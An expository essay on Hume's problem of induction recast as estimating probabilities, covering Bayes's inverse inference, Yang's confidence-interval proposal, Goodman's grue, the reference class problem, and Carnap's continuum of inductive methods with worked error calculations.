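# Hume's problem of induction as a problem of estimating probabilities

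## Hume's argument, and what probability adds to it

The problem of induction is to explain what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People reason this way all the time. They expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far, and doctors prescribe a medicine because it has helped most of the patients who took it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its classic form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and, more briefly, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He rarely used the word "induction", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, philosophers began to treat his argument as a distinct problem only in the twentieth century. In Hume's day, people mostly used the mathematics of probability to analyse games of chance. The field has grown a great deal since then,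 and many people have hoped to find in it the justification for induction that Hume could not find.

Hume's example in the *Enquiry* is bread. Someone has eaten bread of a certain colour and consistency, and it nourished them. When they meet another loaf that looks the same, they expect it to nourish them too. Nothing they can see or feel in the loaf reveals what Hume calls the "secret powers" that make it nourishing, so the expectation must come from experience. But their experience is of particular loaves at particular times, and Hume asks why they should extend it to a new loaf, which may resemble the old ones only in appearance. He agrees that people always do extend it, and is even willing to say that they do so justly, but he asks to see the reasoning that takes them from the old loaves to the new one.

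Hume's argument that there is no such reasoning has the following steps, condensed from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*.

1. To get from past loaves to the next one, a reasoner has to suppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this supposition the uniformity principle.
2. Any argument for the uniformity principle is either demonstrative or probable. A demonstrative argument works from ideas alone and reaches a conclusion that nobody can deny without contradiction. A probable argument draws on experience.
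3. No demonstrative argument will do, because there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. Anyone can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire.
4. No probable argument will do either. Every argument from experience already supposes that the unobserved resembles the observed, so using one to establish that very supposition means going in a circle.
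5. So there is no good argument for the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.

The force of the argument depends on how strong a principle step 1 involves. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, the chapter of the *Treatise* that contains the first version of the argument, Hume gives the principle as "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Taken literally, this is false, as Europeans discovered when they first saw a black swan. Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, suggests a weaker reading, on which anyone who reasons from experience treats past cases as evidence in favour of similar future ones. This is hard to deny of any inductive inference, including one whose conclusion is a probability.

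The weaker reading also clarifies the kind of circularity in step 4. Suppose someone argues that similar things will have similar effects in future because they always have in the past. On Millican's account, this inference is well-founded only if the uniformity principle is, so it cannot be what makes the principle well-founded. The argument is circular in this sense even though its conclusion is not among its premises. Saying that experience has revealed a nourishing power in bread does not help either. Hume replies that the loaves we ate had that power when we ate them, but that the hidden nature of bread could change while its colour and consistency stayed the same.

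Scholars dispute what Hume concluded from his argument. Most readers have understood him as a sceptic who held that an inference with no reasoning behind it is unjustified. Others, including Don Garrett and David Owen, read his conclusion as psychological. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, Hume claimed only that reasoning does not produce inductive inferences, which he attributed to custom, a kind of instinct. The text gives some support to both readings. Hume writes, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher he still wants to know the foundation of the inference. The dispute matters less to anyone who hopes to supply the missing reasoning with mathematics, because on either reading Hume denies that there is any to supply.

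### Where a number might get in

Modern readers can easily misread "probable" in steps 2 and 4 as a reference to odds. As Millican explains, Hume uses the word for reasoning that extrapolates from experience and falls short of demonstration, whether or not anybody attaches a number to it. The label covers even conclusions that no sane person doubts. In *Of the probability of chances*, a later chapter of the *Treatise*, Hume admits that it would sound ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise only probable. He proposes to call arguments from experience that leave no doubt "proofs" and to keep "probability" for evidence that leaves some uncertainty.

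Hume also discusses this narrower kind of probability in *Of Probability*, a short section of the *Enquiry*. Opium, for example, has not put every patient to sleep. When the record is mixed like this, he says, people weight each possible outcome in proportion to how often it has occurred. If one outcome has occurred a hundred times, another ten times and another once, they carry those proportions over to the next case. A statistician might well start with the same proportions. But Hume is describing what the mind does once custom has led it to project the past onto the future, and he does not offer the proportions as a reason for doing so.

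Step 3 shows that nobody can prove that the next loaf will nourish, because anyone can conceive of its failing to. It does not obviously show that nobody can prove that the next loaf will *very probably* nourish, since a claim of 99 per cent probability already allows for that failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this gap, and Millican considers it the one major logical gap in the argument. To exploit it, reasoning would have to be a priori (independent of observation) to avoid the charge of circularity in step 4, and it would have to conclude with a probability rather than a certainty to avoid the objection in step 3. Millican adds that it is highly debatable whether any such reasoning exists, or whether it could extend to the uniformity principle if it did.

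Hume conceded that his list of the kinds of argument might be incomplete. He also observed that a person who has eaten one good egg can conclude little about the next, but becomes confident after a long run of uniform trials. He asked what process of reasoning draws a conclusion from a hundred instances that it does not draw from one, when the hundred are by assumption no different from the one. Millican finds this argument weak and blames it on Hume's poor grasp of probability theory, in which the number of instances makes an obvious difference.

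In the *Treatise*, though, Hume seems to anticipate the appeal to numerical probability. He imagines a die with one figure on four of its faces and a different figure on the other two. Someone says that although we can't be certain which figure will come up, we can be certain that the first is more likely. Hume asks what "likely" means here. If it means that the first figure has more of the equal chances, then the speaker has said only that there are more chances where there are more chances. This is true, but it does not explain why anybody should *expect* the first figure.

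That retort works well against someone who uses "probability" to mean only a proportion of faces. It works less well against someone who means the degree of confidence a reasonable person would have, though that person must then explain how the proportion of faces bears on the confidence. So anyone who gives a numerical answer to Hume needs to say early on what the number measures.

### One urn, two kinds of probability

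An urn holds white and black balls. Someone draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back, shakes the urn and draws again.

In one sense, the probability of drawing white is a physical feature of this set-up. If 60 of the 100 balls in the urn are white, and the shaking favours no ball over another, the probability is 0.6 whether or not anyone has counted them. In another sense, probability is a degree of belief, and depends on what somebody knows. The two differ if the balls are all one colour and the person drawing doesn't know which. The physical probability of white is then either 0 or 1, but the person's degree of belief, with nothing to favour either colour, is naturally one half. If a friend then mentions having seen a white ball in the urn, the degree of belief rises to 1, while the physical probability does not change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability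 and Induction* illustrates the same distinction with a coin that has either two heads or two tails.

Some philosophers identify physical probability with how often an outcome occurs in a long series of trials, and others with a tendency in the set-up to produce it. Among those who connect probability with belief, some think the evidence fixes how confident a person should be, and others allow people to start with different degrees of belief, as long as each person's are consistent with one another. Both kinds of probability obey the same arithmetic in the calculations below, so a reader can't tell from a formula alone which kind its user means.

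Mathematicians call the draws from the urn independent trials, because the colour of one ball does not affect the physical probability of the next. Putting each ball back ensures this and also keeps the probability of white the same for every draw. Nobody can take that constancy for granted with bread. Independence here concerns only the physical probability. A person who does not know the contents of the urn and sees twenty white balls in a row will sensibly grow more confident that the next will be white. As Millican points out, if people's degrees of belief about successive trials were independent too, nobody could learn anything from experience.

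### From the urn to the sample

Write θ for the proportion of white balls. The probability of drawing exactly s white balls in n draws is then

P(s white in n draws) = n! / (s! (n − s)!) × θˢ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

This is the binomial formula. The product of the last two factors is the probability of any one sequence with s white balls and n − s black ones. The fraction at the front is the number of such sequences (n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1). With θ = 0.6 and two draws, the probability of two white balls is 0.36, of one white and one black 0.48, and of two black 0.16.

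If θ is still 0.6, the probability that the share of white balls in the sample lies between 0.5 and 0.7 is about 0.67 for ten draws and about 0.97 for a hundred. For a single draw it is zero, because the share must be either 0 or 1. So a hundred instances differ from one in at least one precise sense, even though each is just another ball from the same urn.

All of this is direct inference, which goes from a known proportion to what a sample will probably look like. Given θ and the assumptions about the draws, we can calculate the probabilities and don't need to open the urn to check them.

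### From the sample back to the urn

Hume's eater of bread is in the opposite position. They have the sample, a long series of nourishing loaves, but do not know what proportion of all loaves nourish. Reasoning from an observed sample to an unknown proportion or probability is inverse inference. This kind of probabilistic defence of induction needs an inverse step, from past cases to a probability, and then a direct step, from that probability to future cases.

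The sample share will very probably lie close to θ, but this does not imply the similar-looking claim that θ very probably lies close to the observed sample share. The figure of 0.97 came from holding θ fixed at 0.6 and considering all the samples that might turn up. After the draws there is one sample, and the open question is which of many possible values θ has. The binomial formula gives no probability for any of those values.

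The English mathematician Thomas Bayes worked out a method for the inverse step in an essay that appeared in 1764, after his death. It is possible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that he wrote it in direct response to Hume's *Enquiry*. Richard Price, who introduced the essay of Bayes to its first readers, wrote that Abraham De Moivre had given rules for the direct problem, but that he knew of nobody who had shown how to solve "the converse problem". In modern notation the central rule, Bayes's theorem, is

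P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, such as a particular value of θ, and E is the evidence, such as the colours drawn. The upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before the evidence is considered, and P(H | E) is its posterior probability, afterwards. P(E | H), known as the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and for the urn, direct inference gives its value. P(E) is the average of the likelihoods over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

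Suppose that the urn is either 60 per cent white or 20 per cent white, and that three draws all come out white. The probability of three whites is 0.216 on the first hypothesis and 0.008 on the second. A person who began by thinking the two equally probable should now give the first hypothesis a probability of about 0.96. A person who began by giving it a probability of 0.01 should now give it about 0.21. To predict the next ball, each averages 0.6 and 0.2, weighted by their new probabilities for the two hypotheses. The first person arrives at about 0.59 for white and the second at about 0.29. Both saw the same draws and calculated correctly, so their predictions differ only because they started with different probabilities.

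Priors matter in more ordinary cases too. Millican imagines tossing a very slightly bent coin fifty times and getting 33 heads, a share of 0.66. Hardly anyone would conclude that the coin's probability of heads is 0.66, because few would have expected so slight a bend to have so large an effect. After several hundred more tosses with the same share of heads, they might well accept that figure, but only because the prior probability they gave to so large a bias was not too low.

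## The proposal: estimate a probability and say how accurate the estimate is

Hume's argument may not rule out reasoning that ends in a probability, and Yang (2023) tries to use such reasoning in a short preprint, *Solving the Problem of Induction*. He treats induction as estimating how probable an event is and then saying how accurate that estimate is. He thinks modern probability theory can do both, and that this solves Hume's problem.

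The idea is much older than Yang's preprint. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes asked how to use the number of times an event has happened and failed to find the chance that its probability lies between any two chosen values. Yang asks the same question and, for an event that has never failed, arrives at the formula Price used in his appendix to the essay. Statisticians still work on this case. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) call it an important benchmark for any method of learning from data and offer a new treatment of it. Yang's version is useful because he states each step explicitly, including the assumptions.

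Yang sees himself as completing the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to measure how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. He thinks Carnap was right to use probability but misunderstood the experiment. Yang's main opponent is Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never confirm one. Yang replies that refutation needs induction too. Someone who gives up "all swans are white" after seeing a black swan must first accept that the bird really was a black swan. Yang says this relies on another universal claim, "my senses are always correct".

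### From all swans to the probability of one

Yang first restates "All swans are white" as "the probability that a swan is white is 100%". The original claim is about every swan there is or ever will be, and a single black one refutes it. In the new version, 100% is one possible value of an unknown probability, and the task is to find that probability.

The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed something similar in 1921. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he read "All As are Bs" as "It is probable that any given A is B", and so focused on the next case instead of the general law. Yang's translation is stronger, because it puts the probability at 100 per cent.

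Yang defines probability by the axioms that the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. Probabilities are never negative, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and the probability that one of the possible outcomes will occur is 1. Yang mentions that philosophers still disagree about what probability means, but he doesn't pursue the question. In practice he treats the probability of a white swan as a fixed but unknown feature of the world, like the proportion of white balls in an urn. The symbol θ can stand for this probability too.

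Suppose s of the n swans observed so far are white. For each possible value of θ, the binomial formula gives the probability of that count. Yang chooses the value that makes the count most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. This value is s/n, the share of white swans in the sample. The estimate is 0.9 if nine out of ten swans are white, and 1 if all of them are.

### Confidence from a run of white swans

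Yang does not expect the estimate to be exactly right, since θ could be any real number from 0 to 1. He therefore chooses an interval that contains the estimate, and defines his "confidence" in the interval as the probability that θ lies inside it. To calculate this probability, he assumes that before any observations θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In Bayesian terms, his confidence is a posterior probability from a uniform prior.

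The probability of the observed count depends on θ, and plotting it for every possible value of θ gives a curve. Yang's confidence in an interval is the area under the curve within that interval, divided by the total area under it.

If all n swans were white, the curve is xⁿ. The area under it from some value a up to 1 is (1 − aⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1), and the whole area is 1/(n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

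confidence that θ is above a = 1 − aⁿ⁺¹

Yang's confidence that the probability of a swan being white is above 0.9 is 68.6 per cent after ten white swans and 96.2 per cent after thirty. His confidence that the probability is above 0.99 reaches 95.1 per cent after 300 white swans. The table includes these three figures and others from the same formula.

| White swans seen, with no exceptions | Confidence that θ is above 0.9 | above 0.99 | above 0.999 |
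|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 26.8% | 3.1% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95.1% | 26.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

The top row comes entirely from the starting assumption. The values above 0.9 make up a tenth of the range from 0 to 1, so they get a tenth of the probability before anyone has seen a swan. Thirty white swans are good evidence that at least nine swans in ten are white, but poor evidence that at least 99 in a hundred are. It takes roughly ten times as many white swans to be as confident in a claim that allows a tenth as many exceptions.

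Price's appendix contains the same calculation with a = 1/2. If an event has happened once and never failed, the odds are 3 to 1 that its probability is more than one half. After two successes the odds are 7 to 1, and after three they are 15 to 1. Price applied these odds to someone newly brought into the world who watches the sun return. Yang's observer is about thirty and has seen 10,000 sunrises, which gives a confidence of 99.995 per cent that the probability of sunrise is above 0.999. Yang adds that anyone who also accepts the historical record of sunrises can narrow the interval further.

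### More trials, and a probability that stays put

If the run is unbroken and a is less than 1, aⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the confidence rises towards 100 per cent.

More observations also make the estimate more accurate when the record is mixed. Price imagined a person who doesn't know how many blanks and prizes a lottery contains, and who hears ten blanks drawn for every prize. After 11 draws, the chance that the lottery has between 9 and 11 blanks to each prize is only about 0.08. After 110 draws it is about 0.25. After 11,000 draws, for very nearly the same range, it is more than 0.97.

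Yang bases the general claim on Bernoulli's law of large numbers, by which the probability that the sample share s/n falls within any fixed margin of θ approaches 1 as the number of trials grows. Yang reads this probability as the confidence that θ lies within that margin of the observed share. On that reading, enough trials will bring the confidence in any interval around the share, however narrow, arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. He rests his claim to have solved Hume's problem on this result.

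Yang acknowledges that the argument needs θ to be the same in past and future trials. He calls this constancy "identity" and accepts that nobody can prove it, because there is nothing more basic to prove it from. He says that even a long series of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles down does not prove it, since the series is finite and Hume's question arises again about future tosses. He defends the assumption on practical grounds, saying that people look for what stays constant in a changing world because they can use it, and ignore the changes they cannot master. Yang had argued in *Logic and Paradox* (2023) that people can plan to eat an apple only because they assume it will still be an apple when they bite into it.

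### One number instead of two

Yang combines the width of an interval and the confidence in that interval into one number, the degree of confirmation. A narrower interval makes a statement about θ more informative but lowers the confidence. If d is the width and c is the confidence, the degree of confirmation, C, is the largest value that (1 − d) × c reaches as d varies.

With n white swans out of n, the interval runs from some value x up to 1. Its width is 1 − x, so 1 − d is just x, and the quantity to maximise is

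x × (1 − xⁿ⁺¹) = x − xⁿ⁺²

The slope of this expression is 1 − (n + 2)xⁿ⁺¹, which is zero when xⁿ⁺¹ equals 1/(n + 2). At that point the confidence is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and so

C = (n + 2)^(−1/(n + 1)) × (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After two white swans, the best interval runs from about 0.63 to 1. The confidence in it is 0.75, and the degree of confirmation is 0.63 × 0.75, or about 0.472.

Yang compares this with the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the problem of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Under this rule, after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If two swans have been observed and both are white, the probability that the next is white is 0.75. After 10,000 white swans out of 10,000, Laplace's rule gives 0.9999 and Yang's measure gives 0.9990. Yang calls his measure more conservative, though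 he sees little meaning in comparing the exact numbers.

For an unbroken run, Yang's figure is always lower than Laplace's, because the second factor in his formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), is Laplace's figure, and he multiplies it by a number less than 1. Laplace's figure is the probability that the next swan will be white. Yang's is a score for how much can be said about θ and how confidently, not the probability of any particular event. It does set a lower limit on Laplace's figure. If there is a probability of 0.75 that θ is at least 0.63, the probability that the next swan is white must be at least 0.75 × 0.63. With no swans observed, Yang's score is 0.25.

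### Science and truth

Yang then proposes a new definition of science. Popper counted a theory as scientific if observations could refute it. Yang finds this too lenient. People have tested and refuted astrology's claims, so astrology would qualify. His definition has four elements: conjecture, logic, empirical verification and economy.

Scientists begin by conjecturing a general law, such as "the sun rises every day". Yang sees induction as a way of arriving at such conjectures, not as a kind of logic. For economy, scientists cut from the conjecture whatever nobody could verify. They can't check the law directly, so they use logic to derive particular claims from it, such as that the sun rose yesterday and will rise tomorrow. If many of these claims turn out true and none false, the law has a high degree of confirmation. Yang's probability calculations belong to this last step. By his standard,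 "apples are edible" is also science, and he welcomes this because he hopes it will help ordinary people understand science better.

Yang's main example is Newton's laws. Experiments have confirmed them for falling bodies, cannonballs and planets, and have refuted them at speeds close to that of light and at the scale of atoms. He argues that these failures don't count against the laws in the situations where experiments have already confirmed them. Once a theory is highly confirmed in some kind of situation, he says, refuting it there is possible in principle but impossible in practice. He concludes that Newton's laws deserve to be called true within those limits, and that science as a whole deserves to be called truth "in a probabilistic sense".

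### Four questions the argument raises

A reasoner has to choose an estimate, because the same sample can give more than one. After two white swans, the share of white swans in the sample is 1, but the probability that the next swan is white is 0.75 by Laplace's rule. Yang uses the share because maximum likelihood is a well-accepted criterion, but its acceptance doesn't explain why someone who wants to predict the next swan should use it. The reasoner also has to decide what counts as a trial before calculating the share.

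Yang's figure of 68.6 per cent and the law of large numbers concern different kinds of accuracy. Yang spreads probability evenly over the possible values of θ, then calculates the probability that θ is above 0.9, given ten white swans. The law of large numbers needs no such starting assumption. It treats θ as fixed and describes how often the share in a sample would come close to θ over many samples. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, argues that a method's rate of success over many repetitions does not explain why it is rational to believe its result in a single case, and that Hume's challenge was to explain exactly that. So it matters which kind of accuracy Yang's conclusion depends on, and whether he can infer one from the other.

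Yang began with the claim that all swans are white, but a probability above 0.99 is compatible with one black swan in every two hundred. Observing more swans allows a narrower interval, but Yang requires every interval to have some width, so any interval he can use still includes values below 1. It is not obvious that such evidence can ever support a law without exceptions, or that "the probability that a swan is white is 100%" means the same as "all swans are white".

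Finally, the assumption of a fixed probability needs support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a persistent worry that assumptions like this, though reasonable for urns, will not hold for other inductive inferences. Martin and colleagues use "induction" to mean learning the unknown quantities in an assumed model, and they leave aside the separate step of comparing the model with reality. Yang is replying to Hume, so he has to defend the assumption. His defence is practical, but Hume was already satisfied with induction in practice and was asking for the reasoning behind it.

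## What to count, and how to turn the count into an estimate

Yang's calculation starts from the number of swans people have observed and the number of those that were white. Someone must choose a class of trials (swans) and a kind of event (being white) before counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the inference that Hume questioned as a schema: all observed instances of A have been B, so the next instance of A will be B. The schema suits bread and nourishment, but it allows any A and B, and some choices give absurd results.

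### Choosing the classes

A woman who has just turned 39 will be 40 on her next birthday, but she has been under 40 on every birthday so far. If each birthday is a trial and being under 40 is a success, she has 39 successes in 39 trials. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 40/41, or about 0.976, that she will be under 40 on her next birthday. Yang's formula gives 98.5 per cent confidence (a posterior probability from a uniform prior) that the probability of success is above 0.9.

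The arithmetic is correct, but we can also count the same birthdays another way. On each one after the first, she was exactly a year older than on the one before. That is 38 successes out of 38, and projecting this record makes her 40 next year. We know which record to project because we know how ages work, which nobody learned from her 39 successes.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example where background knowledge helps less. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. After 100 emeralds, the count is 100 out of 100 either way. For an emerald that nobody will examine until 2100, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102, about 0.99,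 that it is green, and the same probability that it is grue, which for this emerald means blue. These can't both be right, because the probabilities of incompatible outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in its definition by arguing that this depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" be the same as "grue" with the colours swapped. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with the date in it. Goodman proposed preferring "entrenched" terms, the ones people have often used in past predictions. That favours "green", but it does so because of past human habits, and a follower of Hume can ask why those habits should suit emeralds that nobody has yet examined.

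The trick does not depend on time. Martin and colleagues adapt an example of Popper's in which the rival to "all swans are white" is "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are all white". If someone looks at swans only in Raleigh, each one will fit both hypotheses perfectly. Bayes's theorem then multiplies the two priors by the same factor, so their ratio does not change, however many swans turn up. A Bayesian can favour the first hypothesis only by giving it the higher prior. Popper called this result "shattering". That seems too strong for the swans, since the observer could look at one in another city. But nobody can now look at the emerald in 2100, and Hume's question is always about cases that nobody has observed yet.

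The Bayesian avoids the contradiction by dividing a total probability of 1 among incompatible hypotheses, so green and blue can't both get 0.99. But the count doesn't determine how to divide it. Yang's assumption of a fixed probability doesn't help either. If emeralds have the same high probability of being green before and after 2100, their probability of being grue drops sharply at that date. So someone has to choose between words like "green" and "grue" before they can say which probability stays fixed.

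Even when we describe cases in ordinary words, we have to choose which ones to count. Suppose a doctor's records show that a medicine helped 80 of 100 patients. Twenty of the hundred were over seventy, and the medicine helped only 8 of those. The next patient is 75 and so belongs to both groups, but the success rate is 0.8 among all patients and 0.4 among those over seventy. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defended the observed-frequency rule, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is sensible, but it leaves open how many cases make the statistics reliable. Patients over seventy who also have diabetes and take the same other drugs may resemble the new patient more closely, but there may be only two of them. If the doctor keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain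 only the new patient, leaving no recorded outcomes to count. A Bayesian can combine the figures for the wide and narrow groups instead of choosing between them, but needs a prior view of how much age is likely to matter.

Even the size of a trial can change the estimate. Someone who has watched the sun rise every day for a week can count seven successful days or one successful week. If they count weeks, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the sun will rise every day next week. If they count days and apply the rule to each of the next seven days in turn, they get 8/9 × 9/10 × … × 14/15 = 8/15, or about 0.53.

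### From a count to an estimate

Suppose that everyone agrees on the classes, and that there have been s successes in n trials. Yang's estimate is the value of θ that makes this record most probable. In the binomial formula, the fraction at the front does not involve θ, so the task is to maximise θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which peaks at the same value of θ:

s ln θ + (n − s) ln(1 − θ)

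The slope of this expression is s/θ − (n − s)/(1 − θ). It is zero when s(1 − θ) = (n − s)θ, which simplifies to θ = s/n. If every trial succeeded, the likelihood is θⁿ, which is largest at θ = 1. If every trial failed, it is largest at θ = 0. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore the observed share of successes, which is the estimate the observed-frequency rule uses.

The value of θ that makes the record most probable may not be the most probable value of θ. Two white swans are certain if θ is 1, but they have a probability of 0.81 if θ is 0.9, so the record gives little reason to prefer one value to the other. Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, also points out that anyone who sets their degrees of belief by this rule, and knows only that one thing is of a certain kind, must be certain that the next thing is too. Martin and colleagues argue that a method that reaches certainty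 from finite experience must be flawed.

A probability of 1 that the next loaf will nourish is too high, even though Yang could reply that a best guess of 1 for θ is not a claim to be certain.

Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from a uniform prior, avoids this by giving (s + 1)/(n + 2). It belongs to a family of rules that the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson described in the 1920s and Carnap later studied in detail. Suppose there are t possible kinds of outcome, and that Nᵢ of the N outcomes so far were of kind i. The probability that the next outcome will be of kind i is then

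(Nᵢ + k) / (N + kt)

where k is a number that the user chooses. Lewis explains the family by imagining a fictitious sample added to the real one. The user pretends to have seen k extra cases of each kind before starting, and then takes the share in the enlarged sample. If an urn holds balls of three colours and ten draws have produced seven blue, two red and one green, the choice k = 1 gives probabilities of 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13.

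With k = 0 there is no fictitious sample, and the formula is the observed-frequency rule. With two kinds of outcome, k = 1 gives Laplace's rule, and k = 1/2 gives a rule based on a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended. As k grows without limit, the real sample counts for less and less, and the estimate approaches 1/t whatever the sample contains. The table gives the probability of another success when there are two kinds of outcome and no failures so far.

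| Rule | After 1 success | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (observed frequency) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 0.750 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| k = 1 (Laplace) | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| k = 10 | 0.524 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| k infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For any finite k, the estimate approaches the observed share as observations accumulate. But after any run of successes, however long, a large enough k still keeps the estimate close to one half, so the rules' eventual agreement does not determine what to expect tomorrow.

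Martin and colleagues object to the second and third rows because their priors are both supposed to express ignorance but give different estimates from the same data. Their own method uses no prior, and after an unbroken run its estimate generally lies between Laplace's and Jeffreys's. The differences are small and rarely matter after a hundred successes, but after one or two they are large enough to change a bet.

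Johnson derived the formula by assuming that the order of the outcomes makes no difference, and that the probability of kind i next time depends only on Nᵢ and N, not on how the other outcomes divide among the other kinds. With three or more kinds, these assumptions (and a few technical ones) lead to the formula but don't determine k. With two kinds, the second assumption adds nothing to the first, because the remaining outcomes are all of one kind, so deriving the formula requires a further assumption.

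Because the estimate depends on the number of kinds, t, the problem of choosing classes returns. After seeing one white swan, and with k = 1, someone who sorts swans into white and non-white gets a probability of 2/3 that the next swan is white, while someone who sorts them into white, black and other colours gets 2/4. The observed-frequency rule does not have this defect, since dividing up colours that nobody has seen doesn't change the observed share of white swans.

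These rules also use only the count. Laplace estimated that history contained 1,826,213 sunrises and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons.

### Which rule is more accurate?

One way to choose between the rules is to ask how far each tends to be from the truth. Statisticians often use the mean squared error. Fix the true value θ, imagine every sample of n trials that might turn up, square the difference between the estimate and θ in each, and average the squares, weighting each sample by its probability. Squaring stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and makes one large error count for more than several small ones. The average splits into two parts:

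mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance measures how much the estimate jumps about from sample to sample. The bias is the difference between the average estimate and θ.

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A single trial then has average θ and variance θ(1 − θ). The trials are independent, so their variances add, and the number of successes s has average nθ and variance nθ(1 − θ). Dividing s by n divides the average by n and the variance by n². The average of the observed share is therefore exactly θ, its bias is zero, and

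error of the observed-frequency rule = θ(1 − θ) / n

For Laplace's rule, the average estimate is (nθ + 1)/(n + 2). Subtracting θ leaves a bias of (1 − 2θ)/(n + 2), which pulls estimates towards one half. The variance is nθ(1 − θ)/(n + 2)², smaller than before because the divisor is larger. Together they give

error of Laplace's rule = [nθ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²] / (n + 2)²

With ten trials and a true probability θ of 0.5, the error is 0.0250 for the observed frequency and 0.0174 for Laplace's rule. When θ is 0.95, the errors are 0.0048 and 0.0089. Setting the two error formulas equal shows that, for ten trials, Laplace's rule is more accurate only when θ is between about 0.14 and 0.86.

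More data would not make either rule better for every value of θ. However large the sample, Laplace's rule does better at least when θ is between about 0.15 and 0.85. But the difference between the two rules' errors shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 trials and θ at 0.95, the mean squared error is 0.00048 for the observed frequency and 0.00053 for Laplace's rule.

So the better rule depends on θ, which the rules are supposed to estimate. Someone who prefers the observed-frequency rule here because ten white swans out of ten suggest a high θ is already using some method of inverse inference, since they are inferring θ from the sample. Lewis argues more generally that we need an inductive method to estimate anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. He compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank one another, where a reader would have to know which to trust before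 finding out which to buy.

Averaging over all possible values of θ doesn't avoid this problem either. If every value from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, the average squared error is 1/(6n) for the observed-frequency rule and 1/(6(n + 2)) for Laplace's. With ten trials that is 0.0167 against 0.0139, so Laplace's rule has the smaller average error. But equal weighting is the same uniform prior from which Laplace's rule is derived.

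### What Carnap concluded

Carnap made this comparison for the whole family in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). He was interested in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* calls epistemic probability, rather than long-run frequency. He supposed that a complete description of some possible world was true, and calculated how well each rule would do there. He did not ask which rule had worked best in practice, because estimating that would already require an inductive method.

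With two kinds of outcome, the bias of a rule in the family is k(1 − 2θ)/(n + 2k), and its mean squared error is

[nθ(1 − θ) + k²(1 − 2θ)²] / (n + 2k)²

As k increases from zero, the variance falls and the bias grows. The total is smallest at

k = 2θ(1 − θ) / (1 − 2θ)²

The best k depends only on θ, not on the sample size. In Carnap's example, 30 per cent of the things in a population have some property, and each sample contains ten things. The best k is then about 2.6, which gives an error of 0.0138, compared with 0.0210 for the observed-frequency rule. The best k is only about 0.12 if θ is 0.95, and it is infinite if θ is exactly 0.5.

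*Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic* (Holm, 2009) sets out Carnap's derivation for more than two kinds step by step. The best k then depends on how evenly the population divides among the kinds. Carnap measured this by squaring the share of each kind and adding up the squares. The sum, R, is 1 if everything is of one kind and 1/t if all t kinds are equally common. The best value of kt is (1 − R)/(R − 1/t). The estimate should therefore follow the sample closely when nearly everything is of one kind, and give it less weight the more evenly the kinds are mixed, ignoring it if they are all equally common.

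Maximum likelihood and unbiased estimation both lead to k = 0, but some k above zero does better unless everything is of one kind. Carnap concluded from this that statisticians had no good reason to prefer either method. This is awkward for Yang, who builds on Carnap's work but relies on maximum likelihood.

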